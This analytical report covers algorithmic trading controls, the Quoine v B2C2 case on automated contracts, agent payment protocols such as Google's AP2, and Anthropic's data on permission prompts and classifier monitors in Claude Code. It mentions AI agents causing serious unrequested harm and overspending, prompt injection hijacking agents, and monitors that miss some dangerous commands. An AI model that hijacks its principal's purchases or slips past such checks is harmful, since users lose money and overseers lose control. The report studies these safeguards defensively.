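Surveillance for manipulation can miss some unauthorised conduct. For example, an employee who secretly buys shares outside the mandate may not be manipulating the market. To deal with this, RTS 6 requires firms to block traders from instruments they have no permission to trade, and to separate trading desks from risk and compliance staff so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trades.

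Surveillance can also fail because the orders never reach it. In March 2026 the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 over its business in contracts for difference, which let clients bet on the price of an asset without owning the asset. The bank introduced a new order system in June 2024, and its automated surveillance missed all the trades on that system until October. Those trades covered assets worth about $3.05 billion. The bank noticed the gap in October but did not deal with it properly until May 2025.

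Better thresholds would not have helped, because the software had no data to apply them to. Comparing the number of orders in the trading and surveillance systems each day would have shown the gap on the first day. The FCA says market abuse could have gone undetected but does not claim that any took place, so the harm is unknown.

### Follow-up and later warnings

All ten firms received individual feedback. The FCA also asked two of them for *attestations*, formal statements in which a firm, usually through a senior manager, confirms that it has done or will do something. It confirmed this in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, and released the data request it had sent to firms. The FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review, but it replied in September 2025, only weeks after publishing its findings, so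 the absence of new requests is not good evidence that it lacked interest.

An attestation makes it easier to hold a named manager responsible, which is an incentive. But it is still a firm's own statement about its controls, and such statements from Knight and Cowen proved unreliable. The FCA would learn more by asking the two firms to show the repaired controls working.

In 2026, the FCA also found failures at wholesale banks. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, these had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions. The weaknesses the FCA had described at the trading firms could be expected to have the same results. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* reports that the FCA also planned to review quantitative investment strategies, the kind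 of trading in which AXA Rosenberg's error went unnoticed for two years.

The FCA is relying on its existing rules to regulate AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes examples of good and bad practice that the FCA published in October 2026. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would deal with problems, and others had no formal process for testing and approving them. The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than a formality. The trading firms' approval procedures would be a reasonable starting point for AI tools, since most of the firms already had a documented process for testing an algorithm and deciding who was accountable for it.

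### Do better controls mean smaller losses?

The FCA assessed whether the firms had controls and how good those controls appeared, but it gave no figures for blocked orders, erroneous trades or money lost. The review therefore doesn't show what losses the controls prevented, or whether the firms with the best procedures made fewer mistakes.

*FCA wholesale markets regulatory priorities*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, states that firms in UK wholesale markets reported 170 operational incidents in 2025 and that failures at third parties caused 26 per cent of them, or about 44. This supports the FCA's concern about firms that depend on vendors they do not understand. But operational incidents include many events unrelated to trading errors, and the figures do not show which controls the firms had.

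Comparing firms by their large losses would take an impractical amount of data, because such losses are rare. Suppose that firms with weak controls have a 2 per cent chance of a serious trading error each year (*p₁*) and firms with strong controls have a 1 per cent chance (*p₂*). The usual formula for the number of firm-years needed in each group is:

*n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

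The value 7.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of finding one that does not exist. The study would need about 2,300 firm-years in each group. If the FCA divided its ten firms into two groups of five, it would have to watch them for more than 450 years.

A study that counted small errors would reach an answer much sooner. If firms with weak controls sent 20 minor erroneous orders a year to the market and firms with strong controls sent ten, about three firm-years in each group would be enough in theory. Real firms differ in size and in what they trade, so the study would need many more firm-years and have to adjust for the number of orders. Every firm would also need to use the same definition of an error, and the more careful firms might record more errors because they look harder for them.

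Regulators are well placed to collect this information by asking each firm how many orders its hard limits blocked, how many of those were mistakes, how many it released and how many erroneous orders still reached the market. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a widely used format for trading messages, already has separate codes for the price, value and quantity checks that RTS 6 requires. Firms could use these codes to report the counts in a common form.

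## Quoine v B2C2: automated contracts at the wrong price

When controls fail to stop a bad trade, a firm may still try to undo it. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, tried this in April 2017. Two of its customers had paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, another cryptocurrency, at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The seller, an English trading firm named B2C2, sued and won because Quoine had no right to cancel them.

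B2C2's software valued a bitcoin at $1,200 and an ether at $50, so the customers had paid about $3.7 million for about $15,000 of ether. The facts come mainly from the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the legal argument comes from the appeal judgment, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The trial judgment counts seven trades and the appeal judgment counts 13, but the totals are the same.

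### Six days without prices

Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making on its own exchange. A program called Quoter collected prices from four other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. Quoter lost its outside prices and stopped placing new orders. The alert for such failures was switched off, so nobody noticed.

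Trading was slow, and the old orders lasted until the evening of 19 April. By then the order book, the list of outstanding orders, was nearly empty. This affected two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange constantly estimated their position from the prices in its own order book:

*profit or loss = amount borrowed × (opening price − price to buy it back now)*

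Suppose a trader borrows 100 ether when the price is 0.04 bitcoin each. If the cheapest offer left in the order book is 0.10 bitcoin, the formula gives a loss of 6 bitcoin, even if ether still costs 0.04 everywhere else. When a loss grew too large for the customer's collateral, the exchange automatically bought ether at the best price available to repay the loan.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
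| 13 April | Quoter stops placing orders |
| 19 April, 11.31 pm | The exchange starts buying ether for Pulsar, using up Quoine's last orders at up to 0.042 bitcoin and then other traders' at 0.05 to 1 bitcoin |
| 19 April, 11.52 pm | B2C2's offers at about 10 bitcoin appear, and the exchange accepts them |
| 19 April, 11.53 pm | The exchange starts buying ether for Tomita |
| 20 April | B2C2 emails Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Quoine cancels the trades |

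B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best prices in the order book, ignoring very small orders. Without a fallback price, it would have stopped working whenever the book was empty. Maxime Boonen, the co-founder who wrote nearly all of it, wanted it to run without supervision, so he gave it one. He first chose a number close to infinity, then one that came to about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 settled on 10, partly so that exchanges would not reject the orders.

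B2C2 also limited the size of its orders, but it calculated size by multiplying the amount of ether by $50, regardless of the price asked. An order to sell 100 ether for 1,000 bitcoin would have counted as $5,000, although the bitcoin were worth $1.2 million. The limit kept B2C2 from selling too much ether. B2C2 had little reason to limit what it received, because that would have protected only the other side. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on its counterparty's controls to stop a trade in the counterparty's favour.

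### What would have stopped the trades

The exchange never checked whether the buyers had enough bitcoin. One buyer, Pulsar, had about 13.5, but the exchange took more than 3,000 from its account and left it with a negative balance. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, admitted at trial that this was poor design. A balance check would have cut Pulsar's payment by more than 99 per cent, and Quoine would have had to recover the rest of the loan another way.

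The balance check would have left the underlying fault in place. An alert on 13 April would have given Quoine six days to fix it. An automatic halt when the outside prices failed would have been safer, since staff can ignore an alert, as they did at Knight. The halt would have to cover the forced purchases as well as ordinary trading. But it would then stop a lender from closing a failing loan, and the lender would lose money if the market really were moving against the borrower.

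A price collar, or band, of 10 per cent either side of 0.04 bitcoin would have allowed all of Quoine's leftover orders and blocked B2C2's. The 0.04 would have had to come from a source other than Quoter, because a band that relied on Quoter's prices would have failed when Quoter did. A band around the exchange's own last trade would have worked that night, since the price jumped by about 18 per cent when Quoine's orders ran out. In an order book with smaller gaps between prices, though, the price could have climbed step by step without ever leaving the band.

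Quoine could also have held any trade outside the band until a person had reviewed it. The trades happened at 11.52 pm GMT, and B2C2's founders watched their trades only from 8 am to 6 pm GMT. But it was 7.52 am in Singapore, so a reviewer there might have seen the trades within an hour or so. The reviewer would very probably have rejected them, since both Quoine and B2C2 recognised the error soon after they saw the completed trades. Review is not always reliable, however, as Citigroup's trader missed an even larger error on a confirmation screen.

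### Why Quoine could not cancel

Quoine's terms stated that once it had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine relied instead on a risk statement it had put on its website four weeks earlier, which warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. The majority added that the statement would not have applied anyway, because it covered prices that the system had got wrong, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price Boonen gave it.

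Quoine then asked the court to read an unwritten right to cancel into the contract. The court refused, because such a right would contradict the written term. Quoine's witnesses had pointed out that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and several cryptocurrency exchanges could cancel clearly erroneous trades. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, excluded this evidence as irrelevant, since those exchanges had put the right in their rules and Quoine had not.

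Quoine would probably have won the case with a clear clause allowing it to cancel mispriced trades. Such a clause should specify how far from the market a price must be, how quickly the exchange must act and who decides. The choice of decision-maker matters because Quoine was not neutral. It had lent the ether, its own mistake had emptied the order book, and Pulsar was pressing it to cancel.

Even with a good clause, reversing a trade is a weak control, because the other side may already have acted on it. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Suppose it had sold 1,000 bitcoin at $1,200 each and the price then rose to $1,300. B2C2 would have to spend $100,000 more than it had received to replace them. A price band avoids this problem because it blocks the trade before anyone can rely on it.

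### Whose knowledge counts when nobody knew?

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, which lets a party escape a contract when only that party was mistaken. If a shop accidentally lists a $3,000 printer at $60 and a buyer who notices the mistake orders a hundred, the shop need not deliver. Singapore has two versions of the rule. At common law, the contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of law, a court can set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

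Both versions depend on what the other side knew, but no person at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. Four of the five appeal judges dealt with this in stages.

The court first held that the programs had made binding contracts. The owner of an automatic ticket machine is bound by each sale even without knowing about it, and traders who agree to deal through programs are in much the same position.

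They then asked what the mistake was. Pulsar had believed it would never trade far from the market price. Thorley treated this as a mistake about the price, which is a term of the contract. The majority disagreed, because both programs had dealt at the prices they were set to accept, and held that Pulsar's mistake was to assume the exchange would work. They cited an English case in which a company settled a claim after its employee used the wrong date in a calculation. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement still stood because the date was not a term of it.

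This was enough to defeat the common-law defence. The majority still considered B2C2's knowledge because it had left open whether equity covers a wider range of mistakes. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Its behaviour therefore followed from the choices of its programmer, Boonen, so the majority looked at what he knew.

Thorley had considered Boonen's state of mind when Boonen wrote the code. The majority also considered knowledge gained later, up to the moment of the contract, and included the knowledge of anyone running the program. Otherwise a firm could discover that an exchange was broken, leave its program running to profit from the fault, and claim that its programmer had been innocent years earlier.

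The question was whether Boonen, even without foreseeing the particular fault, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage. The majority found that he did not. He had thought such trades unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might come about. He had changed his software on 13 April, the day Quoter failed, but Thorley accepted that this was routine. Boonen's email about the breakdown did not count against him because he wrote it after the contracts were made.

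### The dissent, and some objections to both sides

The Singapore Court of Appeal discussed two commentaries on the trial judgment. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer asked how a programmer could know of a mistake that happened after he had finished programming. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to predict the future. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had that kind of mistake in mind.

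That deals with the timing, but the test is still very hard to meet. Almost any price could have an innocent explanation, such as a volatile market, so a programmer can rarely know that *only* a mistaken trader would accept it. A programmer who never considers the possibility is also safer than one who thinks it through and writes it down. Asking what the programmer should have known reduces this problem, but in equity the mistaken party must also prove unconscionable conduct.

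The rule also gives firms a slight reason not to monitor their programs. If B2C2's staff had realised at 11.31 pm that the exchange was broken, they would have had 21 minutes to switch off the program, and B2C2 might have lost the case if they had left it on. Nobody was watching, so B2C2 avoided that risk. The court treats deliberately shutting one's eyes as knowledge, but it does not treat leaving a program unattended outside office hours the same way.

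The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. In his view, any trader would have seen a fundamental error, as B2C2 did the next morning, so he would have let Quoine undo the trades under equitable principles. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He did not think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, since most mistakes involve some carelessness and a mouse chewing through a cable could have had the same effect.

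The majority objected that this would give traders a last look at the deal, when they had chosen a way of trading that did not include one. Mance's test is also much easier to apply at 250 times the market price than closer to it. Pulsar bought some ether that night from other traders at prices between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. A price of 1 bitcoin, 25 times the normal level, was presumably an error too, but 0.05 may just have been a bad price. Traders would not know where the line between an error and a bad price was until a court ruled on it.

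Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 did nothing to earn its windfall. But an exchange can get the same result by writing a price limit and a right to cancel into its terms, and then everyone knows the rule in advance.

Mance's approach would be more useful for language-model agents. The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question, and no programmer chose the price it offers. Thorley expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court might look at what the principal knew while the agent was running, or it might adopt Mance's test, which works however the program reached its price.

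Quoine still faced a loss after cancelling the trades, because it owed B2C2 damages for the bitcoin, in an amount to be decided later. This was a third-party loss. Thorley refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused substantial hardship.

### Statutes and later cases

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under the Act, two automated agents ("electronic agents" in its terms) can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The Singapore judges reached the same conclusion.

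Firms have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot, which had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The case concerned a careless statement rather than a contract between programs, so it does not settle whose knowledge counts when a program makes a bad bargain.

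The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has proposed a model law for countries to enact, covering contracts made with AI and between machines. The UN Information Service (2024) announced in July 2024 that the commission had adopted it, and the UN General Assembly's resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote that December. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot escape responsibility solely because the outcome was unexpected.

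UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* deals separately with unexpected actions in Article 8. Broadly, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Pulsar could fairly say it never expected to pay 250 times the market price. But a court would probably still have to decide whether to judge B2C2's knowledge at the time of the trade or the next morning, so the earlier dispute about timing could arise again.

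A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a new Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws. Firms can also deal with the problem by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

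### How a confirmation step changes legal rights

The American act also covers mistakes that people make when they deal with a program. Suppose a buyer on a shop's website types 100 chairs instead of 10. If the site accepts the order without giving the buyer a chance to correct it, the buyer can get out of the contract by reporting the error promptly and following reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, as long as they have not used or benefited from them. If the site first shows the order and asks for confirmation, a buyer who confirms it loses this right, even if they didn't read it, and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

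The shop cannot remove the right in its terms and conditions, but it can avoid the right by adding a confirmation screen. Suppose one order in a hundred contains an error that costs $500, and buyers who see the screen catch four errors in five. The shop bears an average loss of up to $5 an order without the screen, while adding it reduces the average loss to $1 and shifts that loss to the buyers.

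A shop therefore gains from a confirmation screen even if buyers rarely read it, and has less reason to make the screen clear. A court might decide that a screen as confusing as Citigroup's list of 711 warnings gave the buyer no real chance to correct a mistake, but the buyer would have to go to court to get that decision.

The rule would not have helped Pulsar. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with the other side's program, and on 19 April both sides were using programs. It also may not protect someone whose language-model agent orders the 100 chairs, because the agent made the error, not the individual. If the principal approves the order before the agent places it, the shop has an even stronger case, because the approval, like a signed mandate, is evidence of consent.

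## Spending limits and signed approvals for AI agents that trade and pay

B2C2's program could only offer prices that followed from its programmer's choices. A language-model agent chooses what to buy as it runs, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Payment firms and brokers therefore let the principal set limits, which ordinary software enforces outside the model. These limits work well to stop an agent from overpaying or paying the wrong seller, but the software cannot check whether the agent bought what the principal wanted. Many systems also prompt a person to approve each action, but in the largest published test of such approval, people missed most of the dangerous actions.

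### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, a set of rules by which an agent proves to a seller and a payment provider that its principal authorised a purchase. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure sign-in, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google's *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which added purchases made while the principal is absent. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning AP2 into a common standard.

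AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent *prompt injection*, in which instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a product page, hijack the agent. The protocol therefore treats every language model as a possible attacker. All checks must run in deterministic code, like B2C2's, and no language model may control the screen where the principal approves a purchase.

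The principal authorises the agent through two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the payment provider, such as a digital wallet, checks it. A *closed* mandate authorises one exact purchase, while an *open* mandate lets the agent choose within set limits.

Both kinds carry a digital signature, a code that software computes from the document and a secret key. Anyone who receives the document can check which key produced the signature and whether anyone has changed the document since.

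If the principal is present, the agent fills a basket, the seller signs its contents and price, and the principal approves exactly that basket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well. If the principal will be absent, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed mandates with its own key. The seller and the payment provider each receive an open mandate with the matching closed one, and check that the purchase fits the limits in the open mandate.

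### One purchase, step by step

The documentation includes an example of an absent principal who wants a pair of limited-edition trainers for no more than $200.

1. The agent writes two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of that exact shoe, in women's size 9, from one named seller. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same seller. Both expire after an hour, and both name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them.
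2. A trusted screen shows the mandates to the principal, who confirms his or her identity, for instance with a face scan, and approves them. The software then signs them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller returns a signed checkout for the shoes at $199.
4. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199. The payment provider checks the amount, the seller and the expiry time, and issues a payment token for this basket only.
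5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, which checks the contents of the basket. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

The payment mandate contains a fingerprint of the basket, so the agent cannot obtain a token for shoes and spend it on something else. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how the protocol fits into a wider online shopping standard, says that the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the seller's signature. The seller therefore cannot change the price afterwards without leaving evidence.

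### What the checks catch

| What goes wrong | Do the checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| The price is $219 | Yes, the payment provider refuses |
| The agent tries to pay a different seller | Yes, the payment provider refuses |
| The agent tries to buy two hours later | Yes, the mandate has expired |
| The basket contains size 8, or two pairs | Yes, if the seller checks properly |
| The agent makes two separate $199 purchases | Only if somebody keeps count |
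| The agent pays $199 just before a sale cuts the price to $150 | No |
| The principal wanted a men's size 9 but approved a women's | No |

The payment provider sees a fingerprint of the basket but not its contents, which protects the principal's privacy. Only the seller therefore checks the item, size and quantity at the time of sale, and the seller gains if the sale goes through. Quoine's customers learned that a trader's own limits do not protect the other side. A careless seller could send the wrong shoes, and the principal would have to use the signed records to get the money back.

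The $200 limit applies to each payment, so two purchases of $199 under the same mandate would each pass. The protocol forbids agents to reuse a mandate this way, and suggests that deterministic code should control the agent's key. But it does not require payment providers to reject the second purchase, only allows them to. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget that adds up successive payments, but it is meant for repeat purchases, such as a monthly order. It would be safer to require payment providers to accept only one payment under any mandate that is not for repeat purchases.

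The same specification has a problem with units, like the one that cost AXA Rosenberg's clients $217 million. It defines price limits in cents, and the trainers example correctly gives the limit as 20,000. But another example gives a price limit of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one firm writes a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another firm's software reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000. A test purchase for slightly more than $200 would reveal the error.

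A signature cannot show that the agent understood the request. The agent must restate what it thinks the principal wants, and the principal must approve the restatement. This safeguard works only if the principal reads carefully. If the agent restates an order for shoes and the principal overlooks the mistaken word "women's", the signature makes matters worse because it proves that the principal consented to the wrong purchase.

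In another example from the documentation, someone wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. The standard limits cover sellers, items, amounts and dates, but not "near the main stage". The agent has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, and the checks begin only after that. An unsure seller can require the principal to return and confirm the purchase, but this risks losing the sale.

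The value of a signed approval as evidence also depends on whose key signs it. In the example of the trainers, the key belongs to the company that provides the agent. The protocol allows this if sellers and payment providers trust the company to obtain the principal's consent. But in a dispute with that company, the principal would face evidence that the company itself had created. The protocol also lets the principal sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. This is better evidence, but the principal has to obtain the credential first.

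AP2 has no full equivalent of a kill switch. It recommends, but does not require, that shopping agents let people manage their active mandates. A short expiry time also limits how long an agent can act on a mandate, and AP2 recommends the shortest that lets the agent finish its task. An hour is enough to buy a pair of trainers that is in stock, but an agent waiting for a price to fall might need months.

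### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, which it has also contributed to FIDO, records what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says it complements Google's protocol, which defines the consent, by turning that consent into evidence that others can verify. An agent used it to buy a cup of coffee in a live transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*.

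The same article describes Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard introduced for businesses in June 2026. A firm issues credentials to its agents and sets what they may buy and how much they may spend. The system enforces these limits when an agent pays and records every transaction. In a completed pilot in Singapore, an agent used it to buy digital services. This resembles a trading desk's pre-trade controls more closely than AP2's example does, because the firm sets the limits once for its agents instead of approving a mandate for each task.

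American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework on 13 October 2026. The customer approves instructions such as the seller and maximum budget, and the system creates a token representing them. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that it uses in place of the card number. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the approved instructions limit what that credential can do. The main difference from current practice is that the card issuer learns what the customer authorised before the agent buys anything.

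American Express also plans to protect cardholders against charges caused by an agent's errors. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the agent must be registered and must have sent the customer's approved instructions. The customer must first try to return the goods, and the company may refuse claims that depend on subjective words such as "best". The protection should therefore help when an agent ignores a clear instruction that the automatic checks could not test, such as a request for a cotton shirt, but it would do little for a customer who simply dislikes the agent's choice.

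In a survey cited by ABC Money, 60 per cent of respondents worried that an agent would overspend and 58 per cent that it would buy the wrong item. Signed limits protect against overspending much better than against wrong purchases.

Visa has its own scheme, Intelligent Commerce, and announced live purchases by agents in July, according to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the card industry's shared technical specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that sellers, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. The framework would give them a way to do so. Without a common format, a seller might be unable to interpret a spending limit that a customer set with a different network.

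### Brokers that let agents trade

Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, has let customers connect outside agents to their accounts since May 2026. In September it announced agents inside its own app. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent can watch the market and trade when certain conditions are met.

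Parkiet's *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, a Polish newspaper report, describes two safeguards for Robinhood customers. They must approve every trade unless they turn this requirement off, and the agent can use only money they have moved into a separate account.

The separate account is the stronger safeguard because it works even if nobody is watching. If a customer puts in $500 and the agent buys shares without borrowing, the agent cannot lose more than $500. Borrowing would weaken this protection. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) reports that Robinhood plans to offer cryptocurrency futures with up to ten times leverage. If agents could trade them at full leverage, a 10 per cent price move could wipe out the account.

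TradingPedia also reports that customers have opened more than 150,000 agent accounts and that the agents make nearly 30 million tool queries a day, about 200 per account. Most of these queries are presumably requests for information. If even one in ten were an order, a customer would have about 20 trades a day to approve and might soon turn approval off.

| Scheme | What the principal can limit | Where the limit acts | State in late 2026 |
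|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Items, sellers, amounts and dates | At the seller and the payment provider | Version 0.2, with sample code that uses simulated payment firms |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Permitted purchases and total spending | At the point of payment | Pilot completed in Singapore |
| Amex Intent Intelligence | Seller, budget and other preferences | In the payment credential | No live integrations |
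| Robinhood's agent accounts | Money in the account, and each trade by default | At the broker | More than 150,000 accounts |

Robinhood's limit on the account balance is the least precise of these controls, because it does not restrict which shares the agent may buy. It is also the only one that many ordinary customers use. In July, lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of trading by AI agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

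### How people respond to permission prompts

Trading agents are too new for good evidence on how carefully people approve their orders. The best substitute comes from Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who saw many of these prompts stopped paying close attention.

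In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default with a *classifier*, a program that judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove that users were careless, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. But many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped them, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands automatically.

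Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
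| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the totals and the figures of 800 and 6, and the other two figures can be calculated from these. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier alone stopped 937, so adding a person would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Both missed the remaining 110, so a second check does not guarantee that a command will be stopped.

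Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier research on alert fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers rejected too few dangerous commands even at the start.

These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own money, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

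Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A language model graded the harm. Anthropic also did not assign users to the two groups at random, so people who chose the classifier may have been more experienced or given the agent different work.

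Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of these rejections must have been about preferences rather than danger. Still, people seem to engage more with one plan than with many small requests. This is a modest argument for having people approve a clear mandate at the start instead of each later purchase.

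### Money lost by agents

None of these figures gives a rate of financial loss. Claude Code's users were writing software, and Anthropic rated harm from 0 to 10, not in dollars. Parkiet reports that nobody has measured the investment returns of Robinhood's agent accounts or compared them with trading without agents. American Express has no live integrations for its framework and has not yet started its protection for agents' errors, so it has no claims history. The sample code for Google's protocol moves no real money.

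The lack of figures does not mean the losses are small. Robinhood says its customers are responsible for how they use AI to trade, and a customer who loses $400 because an agent misread an instruction has little reason to publicize it. The loss would not appear in a bank's operational loss records either, because the bank did not lose the money.

Investment returns alone would not show whether an agent bought what the customer authorised, since it could profit from buying the wrong shares or lose money on the right ones. To identify errors, a broker would have to compare what the customer asked for, what the agent ordered and what the customer approved. Robinhood could publish the number of orders that customers rejected or complained about, which would be more useful than the number of queries.

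Shopping could produce better data sooner, because customers return things they did not want. Birch cites Meta's statement that purchases through its agent, Muse, average more than $200. A single mistake of that size would rarely ruin anyone, and the customer could often get a refund. The larger risk for a firm is an agent that makes the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

### Approving every action or only the large ones

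Suppose a firm's purchasing agent makes 500 payments a day, 475 of $50 and 25 of $2,000. One payment in a hundred of each size is wrong, and the firm loses the full amount. Over a month of 20 working days, the firm would lose $4,750 on small payments and $10,000 on large ones.

If a person has to approve all 500 payments a day, most of them come after the fiftieth prompt. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the person would catch about 6 per cent of the errors. If the person approves only the 25 payments a day above $500, they might still catch close to 17 per cent of the errors in those payments.

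| Policy | Approvals per month | Loss prevented per month |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 10,000 | about $900 |
| Approve payments above $500 | 500 | $1,700 |

Approving only large payments prevents more loss whenever

*s > a / b*

where *s* is the share of losses that comes from payments above the threshold, *a* is the share of errors people catch when they approve everything, and *b* is the share they catch when they approve only the large payments. Here *a / b* is 6 / 17, or about 35 per cent, and large payments account for 68 per cent of the losses.

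Whether a person should approve every payment depends on how many there are. With 20 a day, the person's attention would never collapse, *a* and *b* would be almost equal, and approving everything would prevent more loss for little extra work. A private investor whose agent trades twice a week should therefore keep Robinhood's default.

In the table, the firm still bears about 94 per cent of its losses if a person approves every payment, and about 88 per cent if a person approves only the large ones. The rates at which reviewers catch errors come from coding and may be too low for payments, because a wrong amount is often easier to see than a dangerous command. Even so, a firm would probably gain more from a better approval screen, such as one that shows the original request beside the payment, than from the perfect threshold for requiring approval.

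A threshold on single payments also fails to catch repeated small ones. If the agent gets stuck and pays the same $50 bill a thousand times, the firm loses $50,000 and nobody receives a prompt. Knight's small orders added up in the same way. Small payments at this firm normally total $23,750 a day, so a hard daily limit of $30,000 on their total would stop the loop without disrupting ordinary business. The payment system, rather than the agent, should track this total.

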